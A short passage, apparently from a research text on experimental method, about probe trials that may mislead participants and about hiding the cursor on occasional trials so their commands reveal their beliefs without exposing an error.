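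The person also learns something false from such a probe, at least briefly. Hiding the cursor on an occasional trial would avoid this, because the person's command would still reveal their belief but they would see no error to learn from. Smith and colleagues' channel trials worked in much the same way.
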